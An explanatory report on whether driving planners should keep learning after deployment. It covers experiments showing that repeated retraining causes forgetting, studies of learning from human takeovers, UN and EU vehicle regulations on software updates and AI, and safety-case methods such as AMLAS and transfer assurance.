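The data came from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving recordings with its own simulator. Both planners take a map, a route and a list of nearby road users, and output a path, so the experiment leaves out cameras and object detection. One planner, PlanTF, has 2 million weights, and the team trained its original version on 300,000 samples. The other, Diffusion Planner, has 6 million weights and produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. Its original version was the one its developers published.

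The seven groups contained 413,939 training samples of human driving, which the planners learned to imitate. The 24 core runs covered each combination of two planners and four methods three times: once in the main order, once in the same order with different random numbers, and once in reverse.

For the closed-loop tests, the team chose 64 scenarios, each 20 seconds long. Eight came from each of the seven groups, and eight came from a group of high-speed scenes that no update used. In one version of the tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. In the other, the vehicles reacted according to the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula also used for the simulated drivers in the Nashville test. NuPlan gives each drive a score between 0 and 1. The team also counted a scenario as passed if the planner caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction, and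 covered at least 20% of the expected distance.

### Why the reference version matters

Research on forgetting usually compares the final network with the network as it was just after learning each group. A company deciding whether to release an update needs to compare it with the version its cars already run. Three quantities connect the two comparisons:

final change = change at learning + (6/7) × backward transfer

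The *change at learning* is the planner's score on each group just after training on it, minus the original planner's score on that group, averaged over all seven groups. *Backward transfer* is the final score on a group minus the score just after training on it, averaged over the first six groups. Training ends with the seventh group, so its score has no time to change, which is why the formula contains 6/7.

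Suppose the original planner scores 0.60 on every group, and engineers try two methods:

| Method | Score just after learning | Final score, groups 1–6 | Final score, group 7 | Change at learning | Backward transfer | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

A has made the car worse by twice as much as B. Backward transfer still shows no forgetting for A and a lot for B, because A damaged each skill during the training meant to teach it, and the metric measures only changes after that training.

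PlanTF behaved much like method A. Over its 12 runs, the change at learning averaged −0.130, backward transfer averaged −0.007 and the final change averaged −0.135. In the main run, the first update accounted for 44% to 93% of the loss at learning, depending on the method. PlanTF had already trained on the scenes in that update before the updates began, so unfamiliar data cannot fully explain the loss.

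### The closed-loop scores

These are the scores when other road users repeat their recorded movements. The last column compares the final planner of the main run with the original on the 56 scenarios from the seven trained groups:

| Planner and update | Main run | Second run, same order | Reverse order | Scenarios lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, original | 0.528 | – | – | 32 of 56 passed |
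| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.364 | 19 / 4 |
| Adapters alone | 0.378 | 0.321 | 0.454 | 12 / 4 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.482 | 9 / 5 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.367 | 0.510 | 9 / 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, original | 0.823 | – | – | 48 of 56 passed |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters alone | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 1 / 2 |
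| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 | 1 / 3 |

The few scores above the original are too close to it to count as improvements. The team calculated a confidence interval for the final change in each of the two scores, in both kinds of traffic, for all 24 runs, and none of the 96 intervals lay entirely above zero.

But a panel of this size can easily miss a small improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.17 for PlanTF and 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. The team therefore tested the eight final planners from the main run on an expanded panel of 720 scenarios, 630 of them from the trained groups. All eight scored below their originals. Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, compared with 0.851 for the original, so the apparent ties on the small panel were probably small losses. The team reported no confidence intervals for these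 larger tests. It chose the extra scenarios after seeing the first results, but did not use any planner's score to select them.

Replay also protected performance only on the stored data. On the high-speed scenes, the average distance between Diffusion Planner's planned path and the human's grew from 4.7 to 7.9 metres even with replay. More than half of this increase came with the first update, when there was no stored data to replay. The experiment never replayed the original planner's training data. A company that still has that data could replay it, which might prevent part of the increase.

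The team also trained planners on all seven groups at once to measure how much damage came from learning them one after another. With full fine-tuning, PlanTF scored 0.480 when trained jointly and 0.258 when trained in sequence. With adapters, Diffusion Planner scored 0.822 jointly and 0.318 in sequence. Sequential training therefore caused much of the loss. But even the jointly trained planners did not beat their originals, so avoiding forgetting would not have been enough to improve them.

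### Scenarios lost and gained

A planner can start to fail in different places while its overall pass rate barely changes. During the main run, each PlanTF update changed the result on 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was training on, from pass to fail or the reverse. The overall pass rate on those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. With full fine-tuning, each of the 32 scenarios that the original PlanTF had passed was failed by at least one of the seven later versions. A passenger who took the same trip after each release could have met a new fault on a road the car used to handle.

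Some of this volatility comes from chance in training. When Li and colleagues repeated a PlanTF run with different random numbers, the two final planners differed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A few lost scenarios could therefore be due more to an unlucky run than to bad data. It is harder to explain by chance why losses outnumbered gains overall. Across its 12 core runs, PlanTF lost 146 scenarios and gained 56, and Diffusion Planner lost 107 and gained 23.

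### When the planned path improves and the driving gets worse

The team also ran an open-loop test on 5,120 recorded scenes, measuring the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's. This error improved in 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, even though the closed-loop score fell in all 12.

The two tests can disagree because the average distance doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. A path that follows the right lane but runs 3 metres ahead of the human's may be safe, while one that is half a metre too close to a parked lorry can hit it. Open-loop tests also miss errors that compound as the planner drives.

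PlanTF's last update with adapters alone made its planned paths worse by an average of 1.56 metres on the other groups, but raised its closed-loop score on those groups by 0.226. The planner passed 13 more of their scenarios and still passed all those it had passed before.

An engineer who approved releases based on either of two open-loop errors would have passed seven PlanTF runs. All seven scored below the original in closed-loop testing, three of them by a measurable margin. Open-loop testing takes few resources, though, and it identified the runs in which Diffusion Planner collapsed. It could therefore help reject bad versions early, as long as a closed-loop test decides whether to approve the rest.

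### The order of the updates

Diffusion Planner's collapse with adapters alone came from a single group of scenes, labelled "stationary in traffic". In the main run, this group came last and increased the average path error on the other six groups by 8.2 metres. No updates followed to repair the damage, so the run ended at 0.318. In reverse order, the group came first and the error rose by 9.3 metres, but later training undid most of the harm and the run ended at 0.776.

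Replay's advantage in final score therefore depended heavily on the order of the groups. It scored 0.510 higher than adapters alone in the main run and 0.011 higher in the reverse run. When the damaging group came first, replay and projection could not prevent the collapse because neither had yet stored anything to protect.

In a third order, the damaging group came fourth, and the next update repaired the harm. Replay finished only 0.046 ahead of adapters alone, but at the worst point its path error was 4.1 metres, compared with their 12.6. If a company had released every version, its customers would have driven with the bad one until the next update. Staged releases and regression tests would probably have stopped that version, but the experiment built each update on the previous version regardless of its score.

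Nobody knows exactly why this group did so much damage. Only 4% of its training samples carry the label "stationary in traffic", which is weak support for the explanation its name suggests, that the planner learned to stand still. The training method may also have contributed, because the team trained without the running average of weights that the published Diffusion Planner uses, which smooths out sudden changes.

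### How far the experiment resembles a fleet

Li and colleagues simulated the stream of updates by dividing existing recordings into groups, which they did not present in chronological order. All training took place offline, and no data came from a fleet running either planner. The PlanTF version used as the deployed planner had never been in service. The results therefore show what repeated retraining can do to a planner, but they can't be used to estimate how often a particular company's updates go wrong.

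Also, in five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples had the scene type the group was named after. The training samples for passenger pick-up and drop-off showed only car parks, but almost all of that group's open-loop test scenes showed pick-up and drop-off areas. Real fleet data may have similar mismatches, but a company is unlikely to use car parks to train a planner for kerbside stops.

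The finding that no update helped also depends on the methods used. In an additional experiment, the team used LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to a network's existing weight matrices. A few of those runs scored slightly higher than the original planner in closed loop. Their driving scores were higher by at most 0.022 when other road users repeated their recorded movements and by at most 0.035 when the vehicles reacted. The panel was too small to confirm such differences.

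### Nine rounds of practice with an expert

Two other studies from 2026 report that driving policies improved when they learned from takeovers. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, tested a method called SAGE on a small physical robot with a laser scanner. The robot drove indoors at less than half a metre a second.

SAGE learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and uses it to decide when an expert should take over. It calculates a risk number, which the paper calls fear:

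F = β × (predicted chance of a safety violation) + (1 − β) × (uncertainty of the prediction)

A second number, called curiosity, measures how badly the model predicted what the vehicle has just experienced. The takeover threshold falls as this error rises:

threshold = τ_max − ρ × (τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ is the recent prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the risk number is 0.6 and the threshold can vary between 0.4 and 0.8. In a familiar place with ρ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.72, so the policy keeps control. In an unfamiliar place with ρ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.48, so the expert takes over.

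The software then trains the policy both by RL and on the expert's actions. Each expert action has a weight of e^(Q_expert − Q_policy), where the Q values are the critic's estimates for the expert's action and the policy's own. The weight is 2.7 if the critic's estimate is 1 point higher for the expert's action, and 0.37 if it is 1 point lower. This lets the policy move away from an expert who is too cautious, but an error in the critic can also reduce the weight of good expert actions.

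In one task, another robot repeatedly crossed the vehicle's path, and the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over nine cycles of driving and retraining, the policy learned to pass behind the other robot instead. Hu and colleagues show the paths from these cycles but don't give a score for each cycle, so it is unclear how large or steady the improvement was. In separate trials, SAGE succeeded 20 times out of 20 in each of four indoor tasks. A conventional planner also succeeded every time in the two tasks with fixed obstacles, but only 8 and 10 times out of 20 in the two with moving obstacles.

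The nine cycles repeated a single task, so they provide no evidence about forgetting. A simulated experiment in the same paper came closer to testing it. Policies trained for 1,000 episodes on one route and then for 500 on another, and SAGE lost less performance at the switch than two other RL methods. Hu and colleagues don't report returning SAGE to the first route. SAGE also had help from an expert policy already trained on the second route, help that a car in a new town may not have.

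### Correcting late takeovers

The second study, *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), used 11,162 driving segments from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In each segment, a supervising human had taken over from the planner. Most involved navigation errors, lane changes or obstacles.

A planner that imitates these recordings directly can learn to brake too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, a pedestrian stands in the road 33 metres ahead, and the human takes over after two seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². The car covers 20 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, so it stops half a metre from the pedestrian. A planner that copies the recording learns to wait two seconds before braking. The method in the study shifts the human's manoeuvre 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. With a one-second shift, the car stops 10.5 metres from the pedestrian.

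Shifting doesn't always work. A steering correction that was right at the end of a bend may take the car off the road if it begins earlier, and some takeovers were unnecessary. The method therefore also considers paths the planner proposed and random variations of them. A separate network, trained on the takeover recordings, scores all the candidates. The best one replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score is higher by more than 0.1. In a sample of the training data, the method replaced about a third of the recorded paths in those six seconds. When the team removed both restrictions, the method replaced more than three-quarters, and the resulting planner did slightly worse.

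The planner then had a single offline update, which changed only the parts that propose and select a path. The team tested it in simulations rebuilt from 587 other takeovers:

| Situation | Original planner | Direct imitation | Corrected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
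| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All situations | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

The updated planner passed 63 more of the 587 scenarios than the original, a difference far too large to be chance. This is a net figure, and Ren and colleagues do not report how many scenarios the planner gained and lost. It could have gained 63 and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 37. Direct imitation improved the total even though it did slightly worse in two of the five situations.

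The team checked its scoring network on ordinary driving, but tested the updated planner only in takeover situations. For these tests, the paper names checks for collisions and invalid paths but mentions none for progress or comfort. A planner that had only become more cautious could pass more of these tests and then brake needlessly on ordinary roads. The other vehicles in the simulations did not react to the car, and the updated planner has no reported road test.

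### Why the results differ

| | ContinualDrive | Hu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | Ordinary human driving | Expert takeovers in the task being practised | Corrected takeovers from production cars |
| Successive updates | Seven | Nine | One |
| Main test | All trained groups and one untrained group | The practised tasks | New takeover situations |
| Check on older skills | Yes | None reported | None reported |

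The most important difference is probably the choice of training data. A takeover shows the planner a situation it handled badly, together with a better response. Most of ContinualDrive's recordings show humans driving normally, and a planner that can already do this learns little from more of them. This fits the finding that even training on all seven groups at once brought no improvement.

The amount of retraining also differed. ContinualDrive went through each group 20 times, with a peak step size of 0.0001. The update from production data went through its examples twice, with a peak step size of 0.00001, and left most of the network frozen. Step sizes in different networks are not strictly comparable, but the second procedure was much gentler and had fewer chances to overwrite old skills.

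The studies also used different tests. Both takeover studies tested situations like those in their new data, where an update is most likely to help, while ContinualDrive counted losses across all its test situations. The same planner could pass the first kind of test and fail the second, so the results do not contradict each other. Yangang Ren, Zirui Li and Chen Lv worked on both ContinualDrive and the production-car study. They could combine the two tests by running the original and updated production planners through ordinary recorded drives and counting the scenes that only the original passes.

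## How vehicle rules treat learning after approval

In the ContinualDrive experiment, updated planners failed scenarios that earlier versions had passed, so a test of one version was weak evidence about the next. Vehicle authorities face the same problem when a manufacturer changes approved software. To deal with it, they approve a specific version and require later changes to be assessed before cars receive them. This procedure suits a network that a company retrains centrally, but works poorly for one that changes on board the vehicle.

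Many of the rules come from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, and its working party on automated and connected vehicles, GRVA. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares the two treaties the forum works under. UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement are binding on the countries that apply them, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also includes the United States, China and Canada, but its global technical regulations are templates that each country may adopt or not.

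### Type approval and the identified version

Under type approval, a government authority assesses a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must then build every car to match the approved type. This worked well when the approved parts were brakes and headlamps, which don't change unless somebody replaces them, but software can change overnight in every car of a type.

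UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software changes made after approval. The manufacturer must have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for recording, checking and delivering updates. An authority audits this system. The manufacturer also gives the software behind each approval an identification number. A register lists the software versions that belong to each number and data for checking their integrity, such as a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes.

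Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to assess whether it affects anything the approval covers. If it does, the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. Software identification also has its own section in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the rule for driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed under the driver's supervision. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.)

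### Why a policy that rewrites itself does not fit

Suppose an authority has approved a car whose driving network adjusts its own weights after every trip. If the register counts the weights as software, the checksum changes after the first trip and the car no longer runs the approved version. If the register covers only the program that runs the network, the checksum stays valid, but two cars with the same identification number can drive differently, so the number no longer identifies what the authority tested.

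Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. The manufacturer can examine a package before sending it out. A car that learns on board changes its parameters without a package, so the manufacturer has nothing to examine before the change.

Even if each car sent its new weights to the manufacturer and waited for a reply, there would be too many versions to assess. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each learn from two trips a day produces 200,000 versions daily, whereas a company that retrains centrally and releases once a month produces 12 a year.

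Learning after approval also makes later checks harder. If a car fails an inspection after a year of learning, the cause could be the original design, what it learned on its owner's usual roads, or a faulty sensor, and the next car of the same type might pass. After a crash, investigators would need the weights the car was using at the time. In a recall, the manufacturer would have to find the other cars that had learned the same fault.

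Small, bounded settings are much easier to approve than the weights of a driving network. An authority could examine a learning program like openpilot's and approve the whole range it allows for the steering factor. Any value the car later learned would be part of the approved design. For a driving network, the manufacturer would have to show that every set of weights the car could reach was acceptable. SafeAdapt gives this type of proof for a certified box of parameters, but tested it on a four-by-four grid.

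Central retraining avoids these difficulties because it produces one new version, which the manufacturer can assess once for the whole fleet. However, it delays fixes. If an update needs the authority's approval, cars with a known fault must either keep driving with it or avoid the conditions where it appears until the authority decides.

### From continuous learning to freezing

In February 2021, Russia proposed that GRVA treat AI as ordinary software. The Russian expert argued that software was a design feature, so the forum should write no design requirements for it and could deal with any risks in an audit. According to the session record that accompanies Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), he also thought it impossible to verify the performance of AI systems. The expert from CLEPA, the European association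 of automotive suppliers, disagreed. He mentioned statistical methods and black-box testing, which checks a system's outputs without examining its insides. But he said regulators still had to address continuous learning in the individual vehicle, as opposed to the fleet.

GRVA returned to the subject in September 2022, when it discussed the views of FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. FIA took what it called a conservative position, preferring supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct examples, and "narrow" AI, built for one kind of task. Carmakers questioned that preference but agreed with FIA about online learning, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Their organisation, OICA, supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. The expert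 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, added that software using AI would have to be frozen and tested first. The US expert questioned the need to regulate AI at all.

At an earlier session, FIA's expert also stressed that the technology should be transparent to consumers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without that transparency, a buyer who reads a test of a car that learns would not know that their own might come to behave differently.

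In May 2023, the supplier and carmaker associations CLEPA and OICA presented a joint paper, *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). OICA's expert told GRVA that the forum's existing regulations were still effective for the ways vehicles then used machine learning. The ITU expert praised the paper's sequence of developing, testing, freezing and deploying software, and advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. France welcomed the principle of validating software before freezing it.

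Industry and the ITU therefore agreed on freezing but not on how to achieve it. Under the industry's approach, a car with a self-changing network would not get approval because the manufacturer could not assess each version in advance. A manufacturer that solved that problem, for example by proving that every version the network could reach was safe, could still apply. A general ban would stop that manufacturer too. Unless the ban defined online learning narrowly, it could also prohibit a cruise control that learns its owner's following distance, or a program that corrects for a badly mounted steering sensor.

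A ban would also not cover map updates, although the ITU expert himself warned that new map data could make driver assistance and automated driving perform worse.

At the same meeting, Japan was concerned about what the technology might do after deployment. Britain thought regulators had to consider the particular difficulties of testing software developed with machine learning. Canada preferred requirements that do not depend on the technology. The European Commission's expert saw a potential benefit in monitoring vehicles in service.

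### The considerations of 2024

The forum adopted its first text on AI in June 2024. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends validating and assessing AI systems before deployment. It also recommends that updates to AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer goes back through certification.

The text is guidance, although its drafters began with a resolution. GRVA changed the title to "guidance document" in January 2024 to reflect how mature the text was. Canada and the European Commission saw no need for the forum to endorse a document that would keep changing with the technology. OICA wanted endorsement because the text would be a first foundation for guidance on AI in vehicles.

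A manufacturer that followed the recommendation would still have to decide what counts as a significant modification. Suppose an approved car stops in 20 metres in a standard test, and the manufacturer treats any change of more than 1 metre as significant. If each release adds 0.2 metres, none reaches the limit, but after ten the car needs 22 metres to stop. Comparing each release with the approved version instead of the previous one would reveal the problem at the sixth release, when the total increase is 1.2 metres. ContinualDrive used the original planner as its reference for a similar reason. A comparison with the previous step would be almost meaningless for a car that learns on board in thousands of tiny steps.

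### The AI group and its draft

Approval authorities soon asked for more help. In November 2024 Britain pointed out, in the Department for Transport's paper *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles*, that several UN Regulations, including those on steering and emergency braking, required a safety assessment, although UNECE had no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system.

Britain and Germany then proposed a group on AI. In their proposal, UNECE's *AI*, they noted that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI features. The forum established the group in March 2025. The EU insisted that the group's work should not prejudge whether countries needed binding requirements later. According to UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026), Sweden supported the group's revised mandate a year later but said that the forum would eventually have to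 clarify how authorities should assess AI.

The group is drafting a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems. The April 2026 draft, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that existing provisions may need to be evaluated to deal with testing and updating AI. The June draft sorts risks into six categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The operational risks include concept drift, where the relation between what a system senses and the right response changes over time, which affects frozen policies too.

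Comments on the June draft show how far apart the participants were:

- Canada wanted the risks to include regression and catastrophic forgetting, which arise from retraining even if no car learns on board.
- Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements, including work that continues throughout the vehicle's lifetime.
- OICA and CLEPA asked for a revised passage on concept drift and a shorter table of risk-management practices.
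- The American Automotive Policy Council, an industry group, wanted neutral statements of fact that would not pre-empt regulation.
- The United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's mandate.
- CITA, which represents vehicle inspection organisations, proposed that inspectors should be able to verify software versions throughout a vehicle's life.

CITA's proposal would be simple to carry out for a frozen release, because an inspector would only need to compare the installed version with the register. For a car that has learned its own weights, the inspector would also need a test of how it drives.

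In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing the organisation that develops the AI. The manufacturer would have an AI management system covering data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, so model updates would not need re-approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among papers for the group's twelfth session. It resembles the FAA's idea that assuring a learning aircraft system would have to include assuring the learning process. However, a well-documented process can still produce a worse driver. ContinualDrive applied its training procedures consistently, and some of the resulting planners collapsed. An audit of the process would therefore help only if the process included a test that could reject such versions.

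Another paper describes continuous learning as incremental training during operation, and maintains that this does not occur in regulated automotive safety systems. Retraining instead produces a new version, which needs validation, assessment and a controlled update under Regulation 156, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs. This fits what robotaxi companies have published about their driving networks, but it describes current practice rather than a prohibition. Whether the claim holds also depends on what counts as learning, since adaptive cruise controls from Kia and Hyundai change their settings while their owners drive.

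### What the 2026 regulations on automated driving require

In June 2026 the forum approved two rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 Agreement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They share a technical basis and apply to systems that perform the entire driving task within defined conditions, including those that let the driver look away on a motorway but may ask them to take over again. They do not cover ordinary driver assistance, so they would not apply to openpilot or to a cruise control that learns from its owner.

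A manufacturer must have a *safety management system*, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system. It must also present a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report significant safety events to the authorities, according to Inside Global Tech.

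A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also contrasts the safety case with a single performance metric. Relying on a safety case makes it more important to know which software version was assessed. An authority could repeat a fixed braking test on an updated car in an afternoon, but a safety case may combine millions of simulated kilometres with road data and expert judgement, and much of that evidence applies to the version that produced it.

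These duties alone do not ban learning in operation. A manufacturer could try to build a safety case for a car that learns, but the case would have to cover every version of the car that learning might produce.

In-service monitoring also works best when the cars are identical. Suppose a fault causes one reportable event in every 10,000 car-days. A fleet of 3,000 cars with the same software would produce an event about every three days, and each event would be evidence about the whole fleet. If each car had learned its own weights and only one had the fault, that car would take about 27 years on average to produce its first event. Sending the weights to a central office would not solve this, because engineers generally cannot recognise such a fault by reading them.

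A second phase of work on the rules, with draft proposals due by January 2029, includes an item called "software parameter adaptation", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The title is broad enough to cover a learned steering offset, a driver's preferred following distance or the weights of a neural network. Other items cover system updates and thresholds, and end-to-end AI, in which a single model performs the whole driving task.

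Japan has proposed that the participants first identify the problems with end-to-end systems, then discuss whether these systems need specific requirements, and only then consider amendments. Its concerns include the difficulty of reproducing a system's decision and finding the cause of an accident. Both would be harder if the system's weights had changed since the event.

The European Commission has suggested an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. It also wants monitoring findings to lead explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval, according to the list on GlobalAutoRegs. Such a review would also apply to frozen software, so authorities could respond if the world has changed since the software was approved.

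### Which rules are binding

The two 2026 rules have different legal effects. On 24 June, 12 parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted to establish the global technical regulation, and three abstained, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Each country still has to decide what to put into its own law. Regulation 185 had to go through a further treaty procedure, and the UN notified the parties on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, according to the UN's notice (2026), so it was not yet in force in December 2026.

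| Text | Legal status in December 2026 | Relevance to learning |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding in countries that apply it | Software identification and control of updates |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting the end of the objection period in January 2027 | Safety management, safety case and monitoring |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Established, but needs national rules to take effect | Same technical basis as Regulation 185 |
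| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | Approval of automated driving systems |
| China's standard GB 44721:2026 | Published; mandatory for new types from July 2027 | National rules for automated driving |
| Considerations on AI, 2024 | Guidance | Validation before deployment; recertification after significant changes |
| AI group's reference document | Draft guidance | Risks such as concept drift, and ways to manage them |

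UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) places explanations and examples beside the text of the two 2026 rules to help manufacturers and authorities interpret them. GRVA sent a later version to the forum's November session, and adoption is planned for March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September GRVA also adopted amendments to Regulation 156 on software identification and updates.

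The EU already had its own procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). In 2026 the European Commission widened the regulation's scope and adapted several definitions to the UN framework. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system as well.

### How other European laws deal with learning

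The EU's AI Act directly addresses systems that continue to learn after sale. In its original 2024 text, Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operation. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But a change that the system makes by learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

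That exception would suit a learned steering factor with fixed limits. It is much less useful for a driving network, because the provider can describe the training method in advance but not how the network will behave after every possible sequence of trips.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the provisions on feedback loops and predetermined changes can affect vehicles under EU type approval only through vehicle legislation. The text requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components.

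The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must also set limits for the safety functions, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules during learning if this could create a hazard. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that learned before sale and has since been frozen. The regulation does not cover ordinary road vehicles, but its approach is similar to projection in adaptive control.

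Aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. It leaves online learning for later work. The FAA's roadmap makes a similar distinction. Both agencies can consider adaptive systems in future, but neither has given manufacturers a complete method for approving an aircraft whose neural network keeps learning in service.

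### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems was in force. A company can therefore install a retrained driving network without federal approval, as long as the vehicle still meets the general standards. State permits can add conditions.

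NHTSA helped draft the global technical regulation and asked for public comments in January 2026, including on whether the draft would conflict with US standards or affect innovation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should begin a process to incorporate some or all of an established regulation. A party that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing.

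US policy since April 2025 has aimed to prioritise safety, promote innovation and remove regulatory barriers, according to an NHTSA notice on exemptions for commercial deployment. On 31 July 2026, the agency began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The proposed topics include safety cases, continuous monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement", and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

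## The safety case for freezing or limiting learning

Much of the evidence in a safety case describes one version of the software, so engineers have to work out which parts of the case still hold after each update. If a car changed its own policy after every trip, they would have to do this each time.

### Claims about one model

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Researchers at the University of York have developed a six-stage method for doing this with components that learn from data, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a camera system that detects stop signs.

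The top claim is that the detector meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. The requirements include detecting a stop sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it and making false detections in fewer than 1% of frames. The engineers translate these requirements into *mean average precision*, a score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. The score must be at least 0.90, including in specified amounts of rain, fog and glare.

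Tests then provide evidence that the detector reaches this score, but the evidence applies only to the trained model that was tested. Training involves chance, so repeated runs produce different models, and the engineers in the example choose one of several that pass. Even moving the chosen model to the car can undermine the results, because the car's computer may store each weight less precisely, which can make the detector less accurate. The engineers therefore repeat the verification on that hardware. Further learning can change a model much more than this rounding does.

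A retrained model can also reach the same score with more dangerous errors. Suppose engineers average the 95% requirement over the frames from all stop signs. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 80 metres in six seconds, or 180 frames at 30 frames a second. A model that misses nine scattered frames on every approach scores 95% and still detects every sign. A model that detects 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none also scores 95%, but a car using it would drive past one stop sign in 20.

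### What retraining reopens

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues looked for a way to update a model without rebuilding its whole safety case. Current practice requires a full new assessment, because even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably. They took their idea from transfer learning, in which engineers keep some layers of a network and retrain the rest. In *transfer assurance*, engineers likewise keep some parts of the safety case and reassess the others.

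Suppose the stop-sign detector needs retraining on new images of heavy rain, while its task and the area where the car drives stay the same. The work might then divide like this:

| AMLAS stage | Content in the stop-sign example | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Required detection distance and error limits | Keep, after checking that the task and environment are unchanged |
| 2. Requirements | Minimum score in specified weather and light | Keep, unless the new rain is heavier than the range covers |
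| 3. Data | Relevant images, accurate labels, enough examples of each condition | Keep the checks on old labels; check the new images and the combined set |
| 4. Learning | Record of design choices and internal test results | Redo |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests, including difficult weather | Redo for the new model |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the car's own computer | Redo |

Picardi and colleagues suggest that frozen parts of a network may also need no new assurance work, but this is doubtful for any claim about behaviour. In the earlier braking planner with two weights, changing one was enough to spoil behaviour that depended on both. Engineers can keep the evidence about where old images came from, but they have to test the whole model's output again.

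Transfer assurance also includes monitors that show when the safety case may no longer hold. Engineers look for assumptions that could become false and choose a measurement to check each one. For example, if fog makes a sign detector unreliable, a moisture sensor can show when the air is too misty. If the detector reports a 30 mph sign while GPS places the car on a British motorway, the detection is probably false.

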